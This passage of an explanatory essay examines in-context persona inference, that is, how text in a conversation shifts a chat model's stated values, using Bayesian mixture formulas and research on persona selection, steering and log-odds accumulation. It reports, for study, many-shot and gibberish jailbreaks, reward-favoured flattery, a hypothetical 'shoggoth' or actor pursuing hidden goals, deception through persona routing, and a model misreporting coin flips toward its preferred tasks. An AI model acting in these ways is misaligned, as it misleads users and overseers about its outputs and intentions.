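where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises. Later the better fit can win, which would explain the lost ability. A longer list of tasks raises the penalty and delays the change, and wider networks appear to pay a smaller penalty and memorise more.

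Wurgaft and colleagues have a decent reply to the worry that a theory which counts either prior as Bayesian can accommodate anything. Their formula has only three adjustable constants for each setting, and it also predicted transformers' outputs under training conditions they hadn't used to set those constants. In the linear-rule task, it accounted for about 97% of the variation in those outputs. They think it makes little sense to ask whether in-context learning is Bayesian without specifying the assumptions. GINC's failure on new concepts fits this account, since we would expect a model trained on five concepts to memorise them.

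A chat model might only be able to use kinds of text it has stored, or it might also be able to work out a new kind from the context. These experiments suggest that varied training data favours the second possibility, and web text is extremely varied.

### From synthetic data to web text

Feder and Urbanke's sources have at most 64 symbols, and their largest model has 26 million parameters. There are three reasons to be careful about applying such results to a chat model.

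One reason transformers may fall short of Bayesian prediction is limited capacity. Feder and Urbanke trained some models on sequences in which each symbol stood for a hidden pair of values, with a new code for each sequence. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the pairs (excess losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits against 0.124). Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040, close to the ideal of 0.038. Small transformers can also appear to use a different method. On linear rules, those with one or a few layers behave like gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Panwar and colleagues suggest that this may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such small networks can manage. Chat models are far larger, but they also train on far more varied text. We don't know how close they come to Bayesian inference, because there is no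 exact solution to compare them with.

A match in behaviour also doesn't show that the model computes a posterior. In Feder and Urbanke's words, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, add that quite different posteriors can lead to the same predictions. They propose to have a model continue a sequence many times and to infer its implied belief from the continuations. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, for example, the share of ones varied between the completed sequences almost exactly as it would under the true posterior. The method only works if the order of the data carries little or no information, but the order of a conversation carries a lot.

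*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* studies the activations of small transformers trained on sequences from three hidden tasks, such as rolls of three differently loaded dice. Activations in the middle layers were close to a weighted average of three directions, one for each task, and the weights followed the exact posterior over the tasks. When the researchers replaced the weights in this average with arbitrary ones, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture. So these models represent something like a posterior and use it to make predictions. But this description didn't hold for strings of brackets hidden among random tokens, where the right prediction depends on the whole history of brackets and can't be made from a short summary. It isn't obvious whether a conversation is more like the dice rolls or the strings of brackets.

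Persona inference is a claim about a chat model's answers, so it depends little on whether the model computes a posterior or only answers as if it did. The distinction would matter to someone who wanted to find the posterior inside the model and edit it.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the set of concepts or the prior over them. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers chose the sources, so they could calculate the true posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that for natural language, where the true posterior is unknown, earlier studies could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts or memorised templates. Feder and Urbanke go further and argue that there is no ideal Bayesian for the model to imitate if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Web pages quote and copy each other and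 switch speakers halfway through, so they are a poor fit for fresh draws from a stable family.

The mixture formula still holds despite all this, but only because it assumes so little. A perfect predictor of web text would still give the correct $p(y \mid x)$, and one could split that probability by topic, author, website or mood, and the equation would hold each time. We can't infer from it which split a real model has learned, or whether it has learned any. To predict how a chat model's values will shift, researchers have to name the concepts in advance and then check whether the model's answers follow them.

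## The persona as the hidden concept

In-context persona inference specifies its hidden concept in advance as the character who speaks in the model's replies. We can test that claim only if we define "character" narrowly enough that some changes in a model's answers would not count as changes in character.

### What counts as a persona

A persona is a hypothesis about the speaker of the replies that gives a probability to every answer to every question, including questions the conversation hasn't reached. Write $z$ for the persona, $x$ for a value question, $y$ for an answer and $c$ for the rest of the context. The mixture formula becomes

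$$p(y \mid x, c) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, c, z)\, p(z \mid x, c)$$

*R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on adapting AI agents' personas to their tasks, describes a model's behaviour in the same form. It calls $p(z \mid x, c)$ persona selection and $p(y \mid x, c, z)$ persona realisation, which is how the model portrays the selected character.

Suppose only two personas are in play and the context matters only through them. If the default persona gives some answer with probability $a_0$, the other persona gives it with probability $a_1$, and the other persona's posterior is $\pi$, then the model gives that answer with probability

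$$a_0 + \pi\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

Suppose the default persona insists that a promise must be kept 20% of the time and the grandfather-like character does so 90% of the time. The posteriors worked out earlier for that character were 1% with no evidence, 17% after one passage and 80% after two, so the model would insist on the promise 21%, 32% and 76% of the time. The formula also makes the theory falsifiable. When the two characters agree on a question, $a_1 - a_0$ is zero, so evidence about the speaker should not change the answer.

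A trait is a single property, such as a tolerance for risk. If a passage about a love of gambling changes only the model's answers about gambling, a trait is enough to explain the change. A persona combines many traits, so if the model has inferred one, its answers on subjects the passage never mentioned should also shift from the default toward the answers that kind of person would give.

A requested role, such as "answer as a devout rural voter", is text in the context. It is usually strong evidence about the persona, but the model may adopt it only partly. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers gave AI agents personas, collected their posts and comments, and trained a classifier to guess the persona behind each text. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. When all the texts came from one model, accuracy was 50.8% for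 Gemma and 42.7% for Magistral. The agents clearly adopted their roles, though a short comment may reveal little about who wrote it.

A model's writing style can change without its values changing. For example, it can talk like a pirate and keep the assistant's views on lying. Style is still evidence of persona, since people who write alike often have similar views, but a new style counts as a new persona only if the model's answers to other questions change with it.

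It's harder to separate the persona from what the model infers about the user. When a single word, "liberal" or "conservative", in a user's self-description changed political answers, the model may have inferred the user's politics and tailored its reply to please them. The default persona could do that, in which case $p(y \mid x, c, z)$ would change while the posterior over $z$ stayed the same. The answers could also have changed because the model inferred that a different sort of assistant was speaking, and we can't tell which happened from the answers alone.

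Finally, a persona is distinct from the conversation it appears in. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model, if any, could count as a mind, calls a model running on one conversation a virtual instance. A value shift partway through a chat changes the persona within the same virtual instance.

### A model that quotes an extremist

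Suppose a user asks what is wrong with a passage from an extremist manifesto, and the model quotes the passage and criticizes it. The model's turn now contains extremist sentences. By the definition above, the persona is whoever best accounts for the whole reply, including the quotation marks and the criticism.

In an invented example, the passage alone might be 1,000 times more probable from an extremist than from the default assistant. If the user has asked for the passage to be quoted and criticised, the default assistant is nearly as likely to write it, so the ratio drops to perhaps 2. The criticism that follows is 100 times less probable from an extremist. The whole reply is therefore 50 times more probable from the default assistant, and the model should answer the next question about values as it ordinarily would.

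To infer the persona correctly, a model has to distinguish the speaker from the people the speaker mentions. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs and goals of both. The paper also cites evidence that models of the time had trouble with negation and with keeping track of who is who. Unlike an ideal Bayesian reader, a model with these problems would partly treat a quotation as the speaker's own words, and its values might drift a little after a hostile one.

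Marks and colleagues describe a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls misbehaviour and is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Activity in that feature alone therefore can't show whether such a character is speaking or only being quoted.

### From hidden authors to the persona selection model

Andreas introduces the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it write new ones. The new articles contradicted one another, but 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the other 36% only with a type O author. A simple readout of the network's internal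 state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

For real text, Andreas replaces the three types with a population of people whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, which in turn leads to the words. A language model receives only the words, but to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that..." plausibly, it has to infer what else someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe.

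*Simulators* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes it produces. The post compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the grades reflect what the students know. In the same way, a belief or goal that appears in a model's output belongs to a simulacrum, and one model can simulate characters with opposite goals. The argument depends on the model's training, which scores each predicted token by whether it matches the text, regardless of its consequences. Janus contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which tends to produce agents that pursue a reward.

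Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, prefer to think of a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than an actor who has studied one part. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model can answer every question without having picked one. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues add that the text introducing the character is short, so the conversation can extend or overwrite it, whether or not the user means it to. Their account is very close to in-context persona inference, but without the probabilities. However, they limited it to pretrained models and said the effect of fine-tuning on it was unclear.

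The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, extends the idea to chat models. In their account, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each example shifts weight toward hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the trained reply and away from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context both affect which version of the Assistant appears, and that version's traits largely determine the reply.

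Most of the post is about training, but it applies the same reasoning to context. Many-shot jailbreaks are prompts filled with sample dialogues in which an assistant grants harmful requests. Marks and colleagues read them as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant grants every request. Their hypotheses are mostly versions of the Assistant rather than other characters who replace it. The formula has no term for this difference, so an assistant with the grandfather's views on promises and an actual shopkeeper would both simply be values of $z$.

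### The argument, premise by premise

The case for in-context persona inference has five premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas.
2. Values cluster within personas, so evidence about some of a speaker's traits is evidence about their values.
3. Post-training favours one persona without deleting the rest.
4. Text in the context is evidence about who is speaking.
5. The model's answers follow the persona it infers.

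If all five hold, text that favours another persona will change a model's answers to value questions, even questions the text never mentions.

A sceptic can accept that models predict text well but deny that they simulate anyone. In an example Andreas gives, a version of GPT-3 writes a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and then recalls her always making it for them, which nobody with a coherent memory would write. Pretraining text also has few labels for its authors' beliefs, and systems that learn hidden structure without labels often learn the wrong one. Andreas replies that models need only infer approximate, partial representations, and only sometimes. Newer models rarely contradict themselves so quickly, but the persona they infer may still be partial, such as "some sort of conservative" rather than a particular thinker.

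Andreas cites a test by Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the prompts had information about the test questions, so the model must have inferred the author's other beliefs from the kind of author each prompt suggested.

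These were factual beliefs, though, and people combine moral values in many ways. Someone who is strict about promises may be relaxed about taxes. The argument requires only a correlation, but a weak correlation means a small $a_1 - a_0$ and a small shift. We should expect shifts to spread easily between political questions, where opinions are strongly correlated, and less easily from politics to promise-keeping.

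*The Assistant Axis* reports that several chat models can represent a variety of personas, default to a helpful Assistant and sometimes drift away from it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* examines one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in more detail. The model wrote one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles, from librarian to dragon, and then judged in each role whether it had written a given summary. As the plain Assistant, it claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. The role that wrote each set of summaries was always the one most likely to claim them.

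In roles far from the Assistant, the model's claims depended on how much less surprising a text was under that role than under the Assistant. The paper tried 22 other personas as the baseline, and none worked as well across roles. It interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant as the alternative hypothesis. The evidence is correlational, and news summaries by a dragon and a pirate presumably differ more in style than in values, but the other characters had clearly survived post-training.

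But post-training does more than make the default persona more probable. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 persona attributes in seven pairs of small open models. It changed one attribute at a time and measured how much the log odds of a model's answer changed, both before and after post-training. If post-training only made the default persona more probable, descriptions of other people should move the answers less afterwards. Instead, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. The changes also varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

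A trained model may follow descriptions better or give more confident answers in general. Either would explain larger effects, but not the opposite change for gender. The effects generally kept their direction, so training changed the persona knowledge without removing it.

**Context as evidence.** What the user writes can be evidence about the assistant, even though post-training teaches the model to tell the user's turns from its own. One reason is that in pretraining text, the way one person talks is good evidence of who is likely to be answering. The model's own earlier replies are more direct evidence, because they are the assistant's words.

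The turn markers themselves also seem to be evidence. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, rather than writing a poem. The model apparently infers even the Assistant's presence from the context, although this doesn't tell us how much weight the model gives a user's sentences once the markers are there.

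A model could infer the right character but portray it badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models grant harmful requests, and it's hard to think of a character who would become more helpful after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues treat both as failures of portrayal. They argue that the string corrupts the opening of the reply, and that once a reply opens with "Sure", a compliant character is the best guess.

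This reply is reasonable, but if every answer that fits no persona counts as an error in the portrayal, nothing can count against the theory.

### What reinforcement learning does to the formula

The mixture formula describes a perfect predictor of text. But chat models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which favours replies that earn a high reward, whether or not anyone would have written them, so the formula may not hold for them.

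A short calculation shows what can survive. Let $x$ now stand for the whole context, $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model $p$. With a KL penalty, the best possible trained model is

$$p'(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Writing $p(y \mid x)$ as a mixture of personas and regrouping the terms gives

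$$p'(y \mid x) = \sum_z w_z(x)\, p'_z(y \mid x), \qquad w_z(x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, R_z(x)$$

Here $p'_z$ is persona $z$ with its replies tilted towards high reward, and $R_z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over the replies that persona would originally have given. The trained model is still a mixture of personas, but each persona's weight now depends on both the evidence that it is speaking and how well it scores on this prompt.

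A model might give a candid persona a posterior of 90% and a flattering one 10%. On a maths question both personas have the same $R$, so the weights stay at 90% and 10%. If a user shares a mediocre poem and the flatterer's $R$ is 20 times as high as the candid persona's, the flatterer's weight rises to 69%. The model then praises a poem it would otherwise have criticised, although nothing in the poem suggests that a flatterer is speaking. An observer would see a value shift caused by context, but the change of persona behind it would involve no inference.

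This is the favourable case, because it assumes that the penalty is strong and that training reaches the optimum. With a weak penalty and enough training, a model can move to behaviour that no character in the pretraining text would show. Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning reached superhuman play in chess and Go without human games to imitate.

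They give two reasons to think that chat models nevertheless remain mostly persona-like. First, post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, though the evidence on this is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Second, reusing a character is the easiest way to fit the training, because developers reward replies that a knowledgeable, decent person might give in conversation, and the pretrained model can already simulate such people.

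Marks and colleagues discuss a strict view that fine-tuning is conditioning, meaning that each training example only reweights hypotheses about who is writing. They call this view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence". They also expect the argument that post-training adds little that is new to weaken as post-training grows, though they had not noticed their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

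### Goals that belong to no persona

A chat model might also contain something other than its characters that affects what they say. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. A looser version of this view allows small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. At the other extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a tentacled creature in an internet meme. On this view, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop playing the role.

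The router view lies between these and holds that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing personas. In the post's example, the model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, neither character lies, but the system as a whole still deceives. The factor $R_z(x)$ in the calculation above acts as a router of this kind.

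Other views add a layer that resembles a character. The model may simulate an actor who plays the Assistant and changes the part to serve the actor's own goals. Or it may simulate a whole story, in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad because that's how such stories go. The Assistant wouldn't intend this change, and examining its current values wouldn't reveal it. Such a plot could make values drift over a long conversation without any new evidence about the speaker's character.

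Marks and colleagues used a coin flip to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows preferences outside the Assistant's turn. The user offers the model one of two tasks. If the coin lands heads, the model is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, one of its favourite kinds of task. If it lands tails, the model is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The user's message breaks off after "it came up". When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

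The experiment used 50 such prompts. Each of five preferred tasks was paired with each of five dispreferred ones, and each pair appeared twice, with the sides of the coin swapped. The bias towards the preferred task appeared throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pretrained base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

This is hard to explain with the mixture formula. The words are the user's, and a fair coin lands heads half the time whoever the user is. If every persona in the mixture gives 50%, so does any weighted average. Inference about the speaker therefore can't produce 88%, and post-training must have added something else.

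On the shoggoth view, the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. On the story view, it has learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles which view is right, though the model's ordinary continuation of the poem request is evidence against a strong shoggoth, which should have goals outside a chat as well.

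Leakage seems the most modest of the three readings. If the default persona's preferences influence what every other speaker says, then a model that has correctly inferred a ruthless character should still answer more gently than that character would. Its stated values would therefore shift less than the posterior alone implies.

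## Why a small amount of text can change the answers abruptly

If persona inference is the right explanation, the size of a value shift depends mainly on the posterior probability of the second persona. That probability can stay near zero while evidence accumulates, then rise most of the way to one over a short stretch of text, even if every sentence adds the same amount of evidence.

### A steady rise in log odds

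If $\ell$ is the log odds of a persona, its probability is

$$p = \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

This function, the sigmoid, has an S-shaped graph. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at a probability of 1%. A small piece of evidence therefore moves a probability of 50% about 25 times as far as it moves a probability of 1%.

With a prior of 1%, two independent sentences with likelihood ratios of 20 raise the probability of the grandfather-like character to 80%, as calculated earlier. If each sentence is instead only 1.2 times as probable when he is the one answering, it adds 0.18 to the log odds. After 13 such sentences his probability is still just below 10%, but it passes 50% with the 26th and reaches about 93% after 39.

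Both cases follow the same S-curve, but only the first would seem abrupt. A sentence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 can change the probability by at most 5 percentage points, while one with a ratio of 20 can change it by up to 63. So the S-shape doesn't by itself explain a shift after one phrase. Either the phrase is strong evidence about who is speaking, or earlier text has brought the model close to the point where the second persona becomes more probable than the default.

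The second possibility is easy to miss. A conversation that has raised the grandfather's probability from 1% to 17% has covered about two thirds of the distance in log odds to even odds. In the earlier example, though, the model's rate of insisting on the promise has risen only from 21% to 32%. If the next sentence raises that rate sharply, it appears to have caused the change by itself, even though the whole conversation contributed.

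The change can look even sharper if the software always picks the most probable answer instead of sampling. The visible answer then flips at a single point, where even a very weak sentence can flip it. That point may differ a little from the persona's transition point. For example, if the default persona insists on the promise 20% of the time and the grandfather does so 90% of the time, insisting becomes the more probable answer once the grandfather's posterior probability reaches 43%.

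### Sentences from the same source

These calculations assume independent evidence, but sentences from one person overlap, as the handshake and the kept word did. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how much such dependence weakens the evidence. Suppose that $k$ reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and that the errors of any two reports have correlation $\rho$. Together the reports are worth only

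$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Applied roughly to the example, a correlation of 0.3 makes the two strong sentences worth about 1.54, and the grandfather ends at 50% instead of 80%. The weak sentences lose more, because the formula has a ceiling of $1/\rho$. With a correlation of just 0.05, any number of them is worth less than 20 independent ones. The example needs more than 25, so the grandfather would never get past 28%.

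Sentences don't have normally distributed errors, so these figures are only a guide. Shao and colleagues also calculate exact weights for reports that are either right or wrong, and are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they are copies.

An ideal reader would apply such a discount, but not all chat models do. Shao and colleagues gave four of them 2,976 small puzzles that stated exactly how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both reasoning at low effort, gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning disabled, treated three copies of one report as worth 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, gave agreeing reports too little weight at the middle levels of dependence.

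In a conversation, the model isn't told how much the sentences depend on one another. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) come closer to this situation in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, where they presented the same natural text to models either as one record or split into several. Splitting the text increased its effect by 10 to 33 percentage points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence, so they do discount dependent evidence to some extent. But if they discount it too little, a few overlapping sentences could shift a model's answers further than Bayes' rule would justify.

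### The log-odds accumulation model

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a real sentence under a real model's personas. Researchers can still assume a form for the total evidence and fit it to behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, does this for personas. It compares two hypotheses, a target persona $c$ and its complement $c'$, which covers everything else. The context $x$ contains $N$ examples, each a question with the answer that the target persona would give. The log posterior odds are

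$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the sigmoid turns them into a probability. The symbols have these meanings:

- $b$ is the prior log odds of the target persona, which is negative if the persona is improbable without context.
- $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence from the examples.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the discount. At zero, every example would count equally.
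- $m$ is the strength of steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. Without steering, $m$ is zero.
- $a$ is the amount that one unit of steering adds to the log odds.

The evidence term comes from two assumptions. First, each answer that clashes with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log likelihood by a fixed amount. Since no answer clashes with $c$ and all $N$ clash with $c'$, the log likelihood ratio would grow in proportion to $N$. The second assumption slows this growth, because earlier work had found that models' predictions improve as a power law when a context contains many demonstrations. The model therefore lets the contribution of the $n$th example shrink as $A n^{-\alpha}$, where $A$ is a constant. Adding the contributions up, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

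$$\int_0^N A\,n^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first.

This discount may reflect dependence between the examples, imperfect inference or both. By contrast, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that evidence from independently drawn examples adds up linearly in small transformers on artificial tasks.

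Unlike the formula for correlated reports, the power law also has no ceiling. If it holds indefinitely, enough text can overcome any finite prior, whereas under the correlation formula some personas would remain unreachable however long the context. The two formulas give similar results over short contexts, so a good fit there isn't evidence for one over the other.

The transition point is where the log odds reach zero. Setting the equation to zero and solving for $N$ gives

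$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This applies only if $a\,m + b$ is negative. If it is positive, the target persona is the more probable one before any examples.

Because of the exponent, the transition point is very sensitive to the prior. For example, with the invented values $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, a persona with a prior of 9% needs about 5 examples, one with a prior of 1% needs about 21, and one with a prior of 0.01% needs about 85. The 1% and 0.01% personas would both be practically invisible in a test with an empty context, but the 0.01% persona needs about four times as many examples.

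### Tests on yes-or-no statements

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 statements and asked whether each was something the model would say. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a language model could not adopt the persona just by repeating one word.

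They measured the probability of the matching answer at 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. For each count they averaged over 100 random sequences of examples, and they repeated this at 29 steering strengths. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model. For each persona they fitted four parameters, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to the resulting 725 averages. They also assumed that the target persona always gives the matching answer and the alternative never does, so the probability of the answer equals the probability of the persona.

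The results followed the predicted S-curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and predicted transition points correlated with observed ones at 0.97. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The data left out came from two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so the model had already been fitted to results for the same persona and the same numbers of examples, with slightly stronger or weaker steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did not test its predictions on a new persona or a longer context. Many of the 725 averages also lay on long plateaus near a probability of one, which almost any S-shaped curve would match. The transition points are a better test because they lie on the steep part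 of the curve. Predicting a switch at 60 examples from the first 20 would have been a harder test still.

Averaging probably also affects how abrupt the change looks. The model fits the averages better than the raw data, and averaging can hide jumps here, as it could with the coin flips. The answers in a single conversation could therefore change more sharply or more erratically than the published curves do.

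The equation was less accurate for traits that a chat model would readily claim, such as an interest in science, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with held-out behaviour. The correlation was 0.96 on a task without personas, in which the language model had to learn scrambled labels for the tone of financial news, though this took many more examples. Since the equation also works for scrambled labels, its success with personas isn't evidence of anything specific to personas.

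The larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the persona after "merely a few examples", and the equation still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. If the trend continues, current frontier models may need very little evidence of this kind. But 70B was the largest model tested, and larger models might equally have been trained harder to keep their default persona.

An S-curve is also weak evidence that the model infers anything. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly the same equation to Llama-3.1-8B as it read random walks over 16 words. Hidden links joined the words into a grid or a ring, and the model had to name a word linked to the current one. A model can get better at this by copying earlier steps of the walk, without inferring the overall shape. After further experiments on the model's activations, Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded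 that it probably does both. A mixture of copying and inference could also produce a good fit to persona data.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the model's activations after answers that matched the persona and after answers that didn't. They averaged each set and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. They then added $m$ times this direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered.

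The reason this resembles a change of prior is easiest to see if the log odds depend linearly on the activations. Write $v$ for the activations, $d$ for the steering direction, and $w \cdot v + k$ for the log odds, where $w$ and $k$ are constants. Steering replaces $v$ with $v + m\,d$, so the log odds become

$$w \cdot v + k + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

The last term, $w \cdot d$, is the same whatever the model has read, and it is the $a$ in the equation for the log odds. In Bayes' rule the prior is the part of the log odds that doesn't depend on the evidence, so a steered model should answer as if the persona had been more common from the start. In an unsteered model the prior is just $b$, which presumably depends heavily on post-training.

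It follows that steering should shift the whole learning curve along the $N^{1-\alpha}$ axis without changing its shape, and that for a fixed number of examples, the answers should follow an S-curve as steering gets stronger. The results matched both predictions over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, this range extended to 3 in either direction for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Beyond a certain strength, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50% even with many examples in the context, so the activations no longer worked as a linear scale of belief.

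Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that these models may represent belief non-linearly, or that the method failed to find a good steering direction. Non-linear representation would be the more serious problem for the theory, because its derivation assumes linearity.

Calling the constant added to the log odds a prior is partly a choice of label, because the equation would be the same if the constant represented a fixed piece of evidence in every conversation, such as an unchanging system prompt. The substantive claim is that the effects of steering and examples add, so a unit of steering changes the log odds by the same amount after 50 examples as after two.

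In the invented example with a 1% prior, steering that adds 1 to the log odds raises the persona's probability in an empty context from 1% to about 2.7%, a change few tests would detect. It also lowers the transition point from 21 examples to 13. Two versions of a chat model could therefore give nearly identical answers in short tests but differ a lot in how much text it takes to change their answers.

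### From labelled examples to a few sentences

If the model updates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, the S-shape seen with dozens of labelled examples should also appear with a few sentences of prose, because it comes from the relation between log odds and probability. However, the fitted $\gamma$ describes yes-or-no answers, so it gives no estimate of how much evidence a sentence about a grandfather provides.

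A sentence in a user's story may well provide less evidence about the assistant than the examples in the experiments did. Those examples appeared as the assistant's own replies, which are the most direct evidence about who is speaking, and they had the same format as the test question. A user's story is less direct evidence and doesn't show how to answer yes-or-no questions.

There is also reason to expect prose to provide more information about a persona than yes-or-no answers do. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, by Yan, Yang and Zhong, gives a rough calculation for five possible personas. A "Yes" to a statement that only one of them would endorse identifies that persona, which provides about 2.3 bits of information. A "No" rules out only that persona, which provides about 0.3 bits. A statement in the persona's own words doesn't have the limitation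 of a "No".

Yan and colleagues also ran the test whose input was closest to prose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements, such as "I don't really care what others think about me", with no questions or labels, and prompted it for another. They then used its activations to estimate how much weight it gave to each of three personas: psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. With psychopathic statements in the context, the weights were as follows:

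| Statements read | Weight on psychopathy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.95 |

The first four statements moved the weight by 17 points, so a little text does have an effect. The rise is gradual, with no sign of a sudden switch, but the set-up could hardly have shown one. The method fixes the starting weight at one third, and the default assistant is not among the three personas, so no initially improbable persona could overtake a probable one.

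A second result from the same experiment is harder to reconcile with an abrupt switch. When 32 statements mixed psychopathy with interest in science, the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements. A Bayesian reader who assumed a single speaker and gave statements from both personas similar weight would be nearly certain of the persona once three quarters of the statements pointed to it. The activations may instead record an average of what the model has read. In the yes-or-no format, the same kind of measure correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model's answers, so it is related to behaviour. Yan and colleagues did not measure answers to value questions after the unlabelled lists.

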